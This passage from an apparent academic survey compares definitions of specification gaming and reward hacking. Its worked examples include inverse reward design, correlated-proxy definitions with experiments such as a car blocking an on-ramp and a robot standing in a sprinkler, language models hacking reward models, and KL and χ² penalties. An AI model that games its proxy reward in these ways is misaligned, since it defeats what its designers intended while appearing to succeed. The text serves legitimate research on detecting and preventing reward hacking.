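Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, reach a similar limit in work on people who rate an AI system's behaviour. If researchers knew what a rater believed had happened, they could treat the rating as a judgement of that behaviour. For example, they could read praise for a robot hand that only seems to hold a ball as praise for holding a ball. But Lang and Forré say that nobody can model such beliefs precisely, since there is no explicit list of the features people use to think about behaviour. They propose a broader model that can represent every set of values compatible with the rater's true beliefs. This reduces the need to model the rater's beliefs exactly, but it also means giving up on an exact record of them.

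Designers also have no expectations about states they never imagined. The expectation of a finished stack still rules out the flipped block, even if the designer never imagined the flip. But the designer's expectations might not settle whether a brick may be stacked upside down. Expectations about success can therefore miss an unforeseen fault in how the system achieves the goal, even though they rule out an unforeseen failure to achieve it.

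### The flipped block, Move 37 and expectations about outcomes

Definition 5 alone does not determine whether flipping the block counts as specification gaming, because it evaluates a reward function by its optimal policies, and flipping may not have been one of them. One can instead evaluate the flip directly, by asking whether it violates the expectation of a stack while collecting reward. The reward condition is necessary because an untrained arm moving at random also violates that expectation, but is not gaming anything.

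Whether Move 37 was specification gaming depends on which of the designers' expectations count. They knew the rules of Go, so their model of the task was correct, and the move surprised them only because they had wrongly predicted which moves a strong player would choose. If E includes everything people expected of good play, such as shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line, Move 37 violates an expectation. An algorithm that used these predictions in place of optimal play would classify the position after Move 37 as possibly forbidden and avoid it without asking whenever it could find another way to win.

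One obvious reply is to count only expectations about outcomes. Mechergui and Sreedharan do this in their work on goals, where the system must produce the result the user expected but may behave very differently from what the user had in mind. By this standard, AlphaGo only has to meet the expectation that it will win, so Move 37 is not gaming. Flipping the block is still gaming, because the designer expected a stack and the system did not produce one.

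This gives the right answer in both cases, but someone has to decide what counts as part of the outcome. In the tea example, the user gives the robot a plan that involves climbing a ladder to reach the good tea leaves, but the robot can't climb. The user expects that, at the end, the tea will be made from good leaves and the robot will have used the ladder, but cares only about the leaves. The prediction alone doesn't separate the two. The same problem arises with the simulated robot that slid along the ground instead of walking.

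Restricting expectations to outcomes therefore removes most of their appeal. The designer's predictions can no longer serve as the standard on their own, because someone must first pick out the ones that express what the designer wants. For Go, the only condition left is that AlphaGo should win, which is the same information as a true reward of 1 for a win.

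## Intent inferred from the designer's reward function and demonstrations

A third approach defines the designer's intent as whatever reward function best explains the designer's observable acts, which include writing reward functions, demonstrating tasks and choosing between results. It keeps the idea of a true reward but treats it as an unknown to be estimated from those acts.

### The written reward function as evidence

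*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to the written reward function. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target over dirt and grass, and she rewards it for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered, and her reward function gives the lava an arbitrary value. A robot that takes the function literally may drive into it.

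Alice chose her function because it worked on the terrain she had in mind. That terrain had no lava, so a function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour. Her choice is therefore no evidence that she is indifferent to lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to ordinary conversation. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Similarly, what we can infer from a designer's reward function depends on what else she could have written.

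To make this exact, they describe each path by a list of features, φ, such as the number of squares of each terrain it crosses. The reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features. Let w* be the true weights, w̃ the weights Alice wrote, and φ̃ the average features of the paths that the robot would take in the training environment if it followed w̃. The probability that Alice writes w̃ is then

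P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Alice is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour in training that is good by the true reward. The number β represents her skill. At β = 0 she writes at random, and at high values she almost always writes one of the best functions available. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward:

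P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*).

P(w*) is the probability of w* before anyone sees what Alice wrote. Z(w*) is the sum of exp(β w*·φ̃) over every reward function she could have written. Dividing by Z(w*) stops a candidate from looking well supported just because it gives every behaviour a high value.

### A small lava example

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over two dirt squares and the other over two grass squares. The robot always takes the route with the higher reward. Alice writes −1 for each dirt square, −2 for each grass square and 0 for lava. The table lists four equally likely candidates for what she really wants. Assume she could have written any of the four and that β is 1.

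Under each of the first three candidates, the dirt route is worth −2 and the grass route −4. Three of the four functions she could have written send the robot over dirt, so the probability that she writes this one is e⁻² / (3e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or about 0.32. Under the fourth candidate the values are reversed, and the probability is e⁻⁴ / (3e⁻⁴ + e⁻²), or about 0.10. Bayes' rule then gives the percentages in the table.

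On a new map, the robot can take a detour over four dirt squares or a shortcut over one dirt square and one lava square.

| What Alice wants (dirt, grass, lava) | Probability given what she wrote | Value of the detour | Value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly what she wrote (−1, −2, 0) | 30% | −4 | −1 |
| Lava is terrible (−1, −2, −10) | 30% | −4 | −11 |
| Lava is excellent (−1, −2, 10) | 30% | −4 | 9 |
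| Grass is better than dirt (−2, −1, 0) | 9% | −8 | −2 |

A literal robot takes the shortcut. So does a robot that averages over the four candidates, because the shortcut is worth about −1.1 on average and the detour about −4.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the path with the best worst case. The shortcut could be as bad as −11 and the detour only −8, so the robot takes the detour. It needs this cautious rule to avoid the lava because the inference alone leaves it uncertain about what Alice thinks of lava.

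### Tests with simulated designers

The researchers tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. They compared how often the path touched lava for a robot using the method and for one that followed the written reward literally.

In two simple versions, the robot could detect each type of terrain directly. One of these modeled reward hacking by giving the robot two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took its reward function literally might head for the lava, but the cautious robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed. In two harder versions, no input directly indicated lava, and the robot instead received 50 noisy numbers for each square that depended on its terrain.

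The method reduced contact with lava in the simple versions and also worked in the harder version where Alice's reward was a direct function of the 50 numbers. It did less well when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. A program played Alice in all of these tests and made only simple, unsystematic errors. Real designers may repeat the same mistake, and they may also be wrong about what the robot's actions do, as in the example of the two switches. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid good things, such as a giant pot of gold.

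Asking the designer questions can reduce the uncertainty. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that buys plane tickets. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward function until the agent picks the right ticket, a nonstop daytime flight for $7. But she forgets to penalise overnight flights, because the agent never wrongly picked one, and next time it does. Her reward function shows only that she thought the $7 flight was the best available. Under the paper's method, she therefore also chooses between two reward functions, one that leads to a $6 overnight flight and one that leads to an $8 daytime flight. In tests with simulated designers, as few as five questions of this kind, even randomly chosen ones, led to better results in new environments than the original method.

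*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also starts from the designer's written reward function. People compare the behaviour this reward produces with that of a reference policy, and the method corrects the reward only where it was too high.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reward design is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that they could approximate inverse reward design by treating the behaviour that the designer's reward function produces in training as if the designer had demonstrated it, and then applying inverse reinforcement learning.

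Early versions looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later versions assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose a path with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Paths with higher reward are therefore more likely, and large mistakes are rarer than small ones. Under this assumption, a person who takes the dirt route nine times out of ten and the grass route once must value the dirt route about 2.2 units more, because e²·² is about 9.

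*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses a similar calculation to examine the objectives of language models. It produces a probability distribution over reward functions, and a wide distribution means many reward functions fit the observed behaviour.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which behaviour is best. Other kinds can be removed by observing someone behave optimally in enough different environments to reveal what they are optimising. But people don't behave optimally, and this creates a problem that more observation can't solve.

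### Behaviour fixes only a planner and a reward together

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The observed policy π is the result of applying one to the other:

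p(R) = π.

Even perfect knowledge of the policy π doesn't determine the planner p or the reward function R. One possible planner produces π whatever the reward, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

Suppose a designer stacks one brick on another whenever she gets the chance. She may like stacks and be good at getting what she wants. She may instead hate stacks and be so bad at getting what she wants that she always does the opposite. Or she may not care about anything and stack bricks out of habit. These explanations predict the same movements in every situation, so watching her longer won't show which is correct.

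The reversal works for any person. For every planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π,

and the perverse planner with the reversed reward produces exactly the same behaviour as the original pair.

The formula for inverse reward design has the same property. If both β and w* change sign, their product stays the same, and so does the probability of the reward function Alice wrote. She would have been equally likely to write that function if she wanted the robot to avoid the target and cross as much grass as possible, but reliably wrote the worst reward function for that purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rule out this possibility by assuming that β is positive.

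### Why simplicity does not identify the right pair

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and a reward, assuming a reasonable programming language. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original, because a program that picks the action with the lowest reward needs no more code than one that picks the action with the highest.

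Some absurd pairs are also very simple. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that always produces π. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Each takes little more code than a program for π. No pair that fits the person's behavior can be much shorter, because applying its planner to its reward produces π.

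Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair, which people would recognise as a fair account of someone's wants and mistakes, is more complicated than the absurd ones because it has to include every bias and its strength. For example, people offer more for goods after looking at high digits in their own social security numbers, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture, is weaker than the rest. Human behaviour is itself complicated, so the sensible pair could be long and still be the shortest way to generate it.

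The problem of the reversed pair doesn't depend on that conjecture. A machine that acts on its estimate of a person's reward function can't treat R and −R as interchangeable, because the best outcome under one is the worst under the other. The same trick works in physics, but there, adding two minus signs that cancel out doesn't change a theory's predictions, so a physicist who only wants predictions can use either version.

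### What counts as a mistake

Choosing between the pairs requires assumptions about what people want or which of their actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and argue that observation alone can't supply them.

They illustrate the difficulty with a poker hand. A player holds a full house that loses only if her opponent has the two remaining tens. He has been betting confidently, and she calls. If she wants the money, she has probably worked out that he is unlikely to hold those two cards. But she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he does hold them. The two reward functions are opposites, yet calling is reasonable under either one, given the belief that goes with it. Watching her play when she knows his cards would help an observer tell which she wants, but only if the observer assumes that she acts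 sensibly on what she knows.

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. Their conclusion suggests that, despite their objection, a few modest assumptions may be enough to infer intent in practice, such as the assumption that people usually do things that help them get what they want. For example, people readily dismiss the possibility that the Lego team wanted to avoid stacks.

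The research on this reply is mixed. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. A better model of human behaviour would then guarantee a better estimate of what people want. But they also show that tiny biases chosen to do the most damage can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic and find that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

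A person's ordinary errors can also lead a robot to infer the wrong reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes simulations in which irrational behaviour sometimes made a person's reward easier to infer, provided the robot knew the kind of irrationality. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one grid world, a person who looks no more than four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further away. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

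*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when a robot makes wrong assumptions about a person's options. Suppose a shopper buys an expensive, flashy package of peanuts because it is the only one she can see. A robot that thinks she also saw a cheap, dull package with more peanuts will infer that she cares about the packaging. In the most extreme cases, the robot mistakes the person's choice for the worst one under her true reward and moves towards the opposite of what she wants.

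Modest assumptions are therefore enough to establish that the Lego team wanted the bricks stacked. Estimating how much the team cared about a scratched table may require stronger assumptions, because the estimate depends on exactly how a person's choices reflect what they want.

### Rewards that mix means with ends

One common, well-studied mistake of this kind is to confuse what people value for itself with what they value because it leads to something else. Their choices don't show which is which. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them more, but find her a healthier ice cream if she loves ice cream and is looking after her health.

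Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show how much can go wrong. The agent usually waits in a common state, where its reward is 0. At each step it has a small chance, ε, of moving to an intermediate state, where its reward is −1. From there it can go to the goal, where it receives a large reward, M, before returning to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state and receive −1 at every step.

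Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1/100. An agent that always moves on averages about 0.97 per step, the best possible. Now suppose the reward function gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1, because people are pleased to see the agent get that far. Under this reward, staying there earns 5 per step and moving on earns about 1.03, so the agent stays forever and its true average is −1, the worst possible.

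To generalise the example, Marklund and colleagues define the value of a state as the reward a person can expect from that state onwards, compared with the long-run average. They prove that if a reward function includes any fixed share of this value, however small, the agent gets stuck in the intermediate state once M is large enough and ε small enough. The standard way of learning rewards from people's choices can produce such a function. This method assumes people compare only the rewards collected in two short clips of behaviour, but they also care about where each clip leaves the agent. If the clips are single steps from the same state, the method recovers the value of each state rather than its reward.

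The proof covers only this small example, but similar behaviour occurs in practice. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues interpret the boat race in the same way, since its targets were supposed to lead the boat round the course. The Lego team also rewarded a means, grasping, and in one of their failures the agent held the brick without stacking it.

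Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, try to keep means and ends separate from the start. Their process begins with a guided exercise in which people reduce a task to its fundamental objectives and find measurable outcomes for them. People give their preferences only after this, and the process uses those preferences to set the weights. The people who describe the task therefore distinguish means from ends themselves, so an algorithm doesn't have to infer the distinction from their choices.

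### Who supplies the assumption

On this approach, specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on the written reward but badly on the reward that best explains what the designer did. Identifying that reward requires an account of what counts as a mistake, and the definition doesn't specify whose account to use.

In inverse reward design, the engineer who builds the inference makes assumptions about how skilled the designer is, which environment she had in mind and which rewards could be the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be expected to work unless these candidate rewards include something close to the true one.

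Designers are the natural people to supply the account, for example by answering questions, because the aim is to find out what they intended. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's statements about their own values changed with the order of the questions, and others in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Using the judgement of a wider community raises a similar problem, because in one study Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

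Two people could therefore agree on everything a designer did, calculate correctly, and still disagree about whether a system gamed its specification. Such disagreements are unlikely when nearly everyone shares the relevant assumption, as with the stacked bricks, and more likely when it is unclear whether the designer valued something for its own sake.

### The flipped block and Move 37 as cases for inference

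Inverse reward design does not easily classify the flipped block as gaming, because it assumes that the written reward led to good behaviour in the training environment, and the flip happened during training. If the calculation uses the real simulator, and the written reward leads to flipping there, the faulty reward will count as evidence that the team wanted flipped blocks.

The calculation gives a better answer if it uses the environment as the team imagined it, where a brick could be 3 centimetres above the table only if the arm was holding it. In that environment, a reward for height and a reward for grasping lead to the same behaviour, just as the two sensors in Lavaland always agreed in training. The written reward is consistent with either goal, so what the team wanted has to be inferred from their other actions. They had first tried rewarding only a finished stack, and they later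 listed the flip among their failures. The best explanation is that they wanted a stack, so the flip was specification gaming. This evidence doesn't show whether they would have accepted a brick stacked upside down, so the inference should leave both possibilities open and assign a probability to each.

For Move 37, the designers' reward function alone is strong evidence of what they intended. They rewarded only winning, and they trained AlphaGo on the same game it played in Seoul. The best explanation is that they wanted it to win, so the move was not gaming.

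Inferring intent from the human expert games that AlphaGo also learned from could give a different answer. Experts almost never played a shoulder hit on the fifth line. If one assumes that they were noisily rational and may have valued style of play as well as winning, one could infer that they disliked such moves for their own sake. Move 37 would then score badly on the inferred reward. To avoid this conclusion, one has to assume that the experts kept to the third and fourth lines because they believed, sometimes wrongly, that it helped them win.

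## Intent as a reference distribution of behaviour

A designer who writes a reward function usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind, such as cars moving the way people drive them. The reward function may fit the goal well as long as the system behaves roughly that way, but fit it badly once the system does something else. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this idea. It represents the ordinary behaviour as a "base policy" and compares the trained system with it.

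### Two demands on a definition

Informally, reward hacking means that a system optimises a proxy and ends up with a low true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues find two gaps in this description. First, it covers rewards that were never reasonable proxies for the goal. A language model trained on the true reward with its sign reversed would give worse answers, but nobody would call that hacking.

The description also doesn't define "low". Language models are often trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward function is learned from people's judgements of the model's answers. If this training goes on too long, the model produces nonsense, which is clearly hacking. If it produces mediocre answers instead, it is less clear whether that is hacking. Hardly any proxy leads to the best possible behaviour, so a definition needs a threshold below which the result counts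 as bad.

Earlier definitions don't correctly identify which proxies are reasonable. The definition from Skalse and colleagues counts too few proxies as unhackable. Setting a fixed limit on the difference between proxy and true reward excludes many realistic cases, because Laidlaw and colleagues found that the difference in these cases can be arbitrarily large in some states.

### Correlated proxies

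Let R be the true reward and R̃ the proxy. Suppose the base policy runs for a long time and someone records both rewards at every step. The occupancy measure, scaled so that its entries add up to 1, gives the share of each state and action in this record. Let m and σ be the mean and standard deviation of R in the record, and m̃ and σ̃ those of R̃. Definition 4.1 calls R̃ an *r-correlated proxy* if

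E[(R̃ − m̃)/σ̃ × (R − m)/σ] = r, with r > 0,

where E is the average over the record. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. It is positive if steps with above-average proxy reward tend to have above-average true reward too. The true reward with its sign reversed has a correlation of −1, so it isn't a proxy at all.

Definition 4.2 supplies the threshold. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for an r-correlated proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

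J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

The proxy itself is *hackable* if this is true of a policy that is optimal for it. Laidlaw and colleagues justify the threshold by arguing that if a policy does worse than the base policy, the designer may be better off using the base policy.

The correlation doesn't measure how the two rewards compare on behaviour that the base policy never shows, where they may differ by any amount. The definition also covers rewards learned from data. If a learned reward has an average squared error on the base policy's behaviour of at most ε times the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε.

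### Traffic, and four other cases

In the traffic simulator, cars join a highway from an on-ramp. A learning system controls a few of the cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The true reward is the negative commute time of all the vehicles, and the proxy is their average speed. The base policy imitates the model of human driving. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed is a correlated proxy.

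The system trained to maximise average speed learned to stop a car on the ramp indefinitely, which can raise the average by keeping other cars from merging. Suppose there are 40 cars on the highway and 10 on the ramp, and merging slows all of them to 15 metres per second. If the first car on the ramp stops for good, the highway cars can speed up to 25 metres per second while the 10 on the ramp stand still. The average rises from 15 to 20, even though the ramp cars never arrive. Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the base policy's behaviour would not have revealed the problem.

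Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in four other environments:

- In a pandemic simulator, the system sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of its decisions. The base policy imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used against COVID-19.
- In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the system gives insulin. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, while the proxy puts the cost of insulin first. The base policy imitates a conventional controller.
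- A language model trains on a small reward model, and a larger one serves as the true reward. The base policy is the language model before this training.
- In a version of the tomato-watering grid world, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The base policy comes from training on the true reward, with a 10 percent chance of a random action added.

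The proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy in all five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for each kind of training. Only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with the best penalty for leaving the base policy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
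| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five cases, training on the proxy alone produced a lower true reward than the base policy, so all five count as reward hacking. Adding a penalty for departing from the base policy raised the true reward above the base policy's. However, these results use the penalty strength that worked best, and identifying it requires the true reward. In the traffic simulator, a penalty a quarter as strong gave a true reward of −54.35 instead of −1.15, almost as bad as no penalty.

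### Why staying near the base policy helps

The penalty comes from a theorem about how far a policy's true reward can fall when its proxy reward rises. Measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the reward concerned. Then, by Theorem 5.1,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

χ² (chi-squared) measures how different the two policies' occupancy measures are. It is the average, over the new policy's visits, of the new policy's frequency for each state and action divided by the base policy's, minus 1. It is 0 if the two policies behave identically and very large if the new policy often visits states and actions that the base policy almost never visits.

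Suppose the correlation is 0.8, so that √(1 − r²) is 0.6. A policy with a proxy gain of 0.4 and a χ² of 0.25 has a true gain of at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8, or 0.125. A second policy has a proxy gain of 1 but a χ² of 4. Its true gain is only guaranteed to be at least (1 − 1.2)/0.8, or −0.25, so it may be worse than the base policy. The guarantee is weaker because the proxy is good evidence about the true reward only for behaviour close to the base policy's, and the second policy's behaviour is much further from it.

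Two policies can make similar choices and still have very different occupancy measures. In the glucose simulator, a policy can give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The usual penalty for language models, KL divergence, compares only the choices. In chatbot training, where one prompt leads to one response, comparing choices is equivalent to comparing occupancies, but KL divergence still grows much more slowly than χ² for very unusual responses. With the KL penalty at its best strength, one of five runs ended in reward hacking, and a judge model preferred that run's answers to the base model's only 12 percent of the time. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 paper, likewise concludes that KL penalties don't fix reward models whose errors are occasionally enormous.

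Staying close to the base policy also limits how much a system can improve. In the pandemic simulator, the best penalised policy closed only about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. The theorem doesn't apply to a policy that visits states or takes actions that the base policy never visits or takes. Even without new states or actions, in some tasks the guaranteed gain is never above zero, although some policy beats the base policy on both rewards. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar conflict for the KL penalty, which must be weak for the model to improve substantially but then also permits large departures.

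### How much of the designer's intent the base policy contains

Both definitions include the true reward, which is needed to calculate the correlation and to check whether the trained system did worse than the base policy. The base policy therefore can't replace the true reward as an account of what the designer wants. Someone who has only the proxy and a recording of ordinary traffic can't tell whether a blocked ramp is a disaster or what the designer wanted.

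*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) makes this gap visible. It keeps the definition but treats the true reward as unknown, so that it could be any function whose correlation with the proxy is r under the base policy. The system is trained to do as well as possible under the worst of these candidates. Nothing limits how low the candidate rewards can be for states and actions that the base policy never visits. In tests, the method did better than the earlier penalty under worst-case rewards. But it is a way of acting cautiously when intent is unknown, and the designer still has to choose r.

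The language-model experiment also lacked a true reward in the full sense. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a model could hack the larger reward model too, given enough optimisation, so they didn't train a model on it. The larger reward model, which stood in for the designer's intent, was therefore another proxy, though a more robust one.

The base policy does add an explanation of the designer's mistake. A traffic engineer who chose average speed made a sound choice for the driving she had in mind. Inverse reward design explains Alice's failure to mention lava in the same way. The base policy also separates poor results from merely imperfect ones. A true reward function can't do this alone, because it ranks policies but doesn't set the point at which a designer should object.

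### How the verdict depends on the base policy

The threshold is the base policy's own true reward, so changing the base policy can change whether a system counts as hacking its reward. Suppose a traffic system trained to maximise average speed earns a true reward of 50, while a base policy modelled on hesitant drivers earns 40 and one modelled on experienced drivers earns 60. If average speed is a correlated proxy under both base policies, the system has hacked its reward relative to the experienced drivers but not the hesitant ones, even though its behaviour, the proxy and the designer's goal are the same in both cases.

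The tomato grid world shows that the choice of base policy matters in practice. The researchers added random actions to the base policy to leave room for improvement, and it scored 5.86. One of the weaker penalties produced a policy that scored 6.24, which is above that threshold. That score would have been well below the threshold if the base policy had been the one trained on the true reward, which scored 8.54.

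The base policy also determines whether a reward counts as a proxy. Suppose the recorded drivers had blocked the ramp so often that high average speeds usually went with long commutes. The correlation would then be negative, so average speed would no longer be a proxy, and a system that blocked the ramp would not be reward hacking by this definition. This result is reasonable if the designer knew about the blocked ramps, because choosing average speed would then have been simply a mistake. It is less reasonable if the designer never looked at the recording and pictured ordinary driving.

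Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that the base policy is a free parameter. A system can do worse than a very good base policy and still be useful. They also object that a single threshold treats a policy just below the base policy the same as one far below it.

They propose two fixed reference values instead. The *baseline value* is what people get if nobody deploys the system. The *orthogonal value* is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In the building game Minecraft, for example, this could mean that every block in a carefully built city turns into a random one. A result V is η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

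V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

In the grid-world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a result of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

These reference values require fewer choices and provide a scale, but they measure harm rather than gaming. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a stack and 0 otherwise. A robot arm that flips a brick instead of stacking it scores 0, the same as if it had never been switched on. The flip is therefore neither detrimental nor catastrophic, but it is still specification gaming. Both reference values also depend on the designer's true reward.

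Definition 4.2, as worded, also has a simpler problem. A Go program that trains badly on the plain reward for winning and ends up playing worse than its base policy would count as reward hacking, though it is only a weak player. The paraphrase by Marklund and colleagues avoids this by requiring the system to do better than the base policy on the proxy reward and worse on the true reward.

Only some recent work uses a base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adopts the definition and proves that its corrected rewards are not hackable in this sense. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, still defines reward hacking by the "intended objective". According to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), hacking occurs when the proxy is much higher than the true reward for some state and action. This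 definition needs no base policy, but multiplying every reward by a thousand would then look like hacking, even though the best behaviour stays the same.

### Who chooses the base policy

*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) describes the base policy as behaviour that the designer had "in their head" or behaviour that supplied the data for a learned reward. The two can differ, as when a designer pictures careful drivers but collects data from a city full of reckless ones. Other people can check the data but not what the designer imagined, even though only the imagined behaviour has a clear claim to be part of the designer's intent.

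The researchers picked the base policies for the five test environments. Human driving is an obvious choice for traffic, but for a pandemic it is less clear which governments to imitate, or in what proportion. A company assessing its own system could also choose a weak base policy after seeing the results. Recording the base policy before training would prevent this, though the original choice could still be wrong.

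A learned imitation of the chosen behaviour may be unsure what the person would do in unfamiliar situations. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) distinguishes between avoiding what one knows the person would never do and avoiding what the person *might* never do. An ordinary KL penalty towards a Bayesian imitator enforces only the first, weaker rule. The same difficulty arises when a designer never imagined a situation, since there is no definite behaviour to imitate.

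Engineers also choose reference policies for reasons unrelated to intent. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of language models trained on mathematics, used the best version of the model so far as the reference, after a penalty for moving away from the original model quickly made performance worse. This is sensible engineering, but as a standard for hacking it would raise the threshold whenever the model improved. A later version could then fall below the threshold while still being far better than the original.

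Some tasks have no ordinary behaviour to start from. The designer could use a system that acts at random, but Marklund and colleagues reject this as a reference value because random actions are almost harmless in some environments and may be very destructive in others. The designer could also ask a person to do the task, if a person can. Otherwise, the designer has to imagine a successful performance, which already requires knowing what would count as success.

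### The flipped block and Move 37 against a base policy

The Lego team had no existing robot behaviour to use as a base policy, but they evidently pictured an arm that grasps one brick and sets it on the other. There, the brick's bottom face rises only when the arm lifts the brick, so that face's height very probably correlates with finishing a stack. Flipping the brick never produces a stack, so it earns less true reward than the imagined policy and is reward hacking. This holds even if stacking was the optimal policy for the written reward, because Definition 4.2 covers any policy that results from optimising the proxy.

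The verdict changes if the base policy is random movement. A randomly moving arm almost never stacks anything. If it never does, the true reward is 0 at every step, and the correlation is undefined because the true reward doesn't vary. No policy could do worse than 0, so the flip could not be reward hacking. We get the right answer only if we choose the behaviour the team pictured as the base policy. Even then, the case of the brick stacked upside down remains unresolved.

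For Move 37, a natural base policy is the play of the human experts whose games AlphaGo first learned from. AlphaGo's reward for winning was also its true reward, so the correlation is 1. AlphaGo won more often than those experts would have, so it was well above the threshold, and the move was not reward hacking. The experts would almost never have played it, but the definition compares the true reward of the two policies, not their moves, so an unfamiliar move counts against a system only if it lowers the true reward.

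If human players had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing Move 37 and AlphaGo was nearly certain to play it, the ratio of the two probabilities in that position is about 10,000. The χ² penalty for leaving the base policy uses this ratio, while KL divergence uses its logarithm, about 9. When r is exactly 1, the theorem's penalty is zero, so the size of the ratio doesn't matter. But a team that was less sure of its reward function might have prevented Move 37 by training AlphaGo to stay near human play as a precaution.

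## Intent as what the designer would endorse if informed

Designers can judge a behaviour they didn't foresee once they find out what the system did. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) builds this into its definition of reward hacking, in which an agent hacks its reward when it scores highly "in a way the system designer would not want if they understood".

They cite Krakovna and colleagues for this definition, although the older wording refers to an intended outcome and doesn't mention whether the designer understands the behaviour. The added clause matters because actual approval would be a poor standard. The evaluator approved of the simulated hand even though it only seemed to be holding its object. The new wording relies instead on *counterfactual endorsement*, the approval a designer would give to a behaviour if fully informed about it.

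### The blanks in the definition

Written out, the definition has two conditions. A behaviour games a specification if

1. it scores highly on the specification, and
2. person d, with the attitudes she has at time t and given information I, would reject it when judging x, which may be its outcome, its method or both.

Farquhar and colleagues make d the system designer, and the words "in a way" suggest that x includes the method. They don't say what the designer has to understand, which leaves both I and t unspecified.

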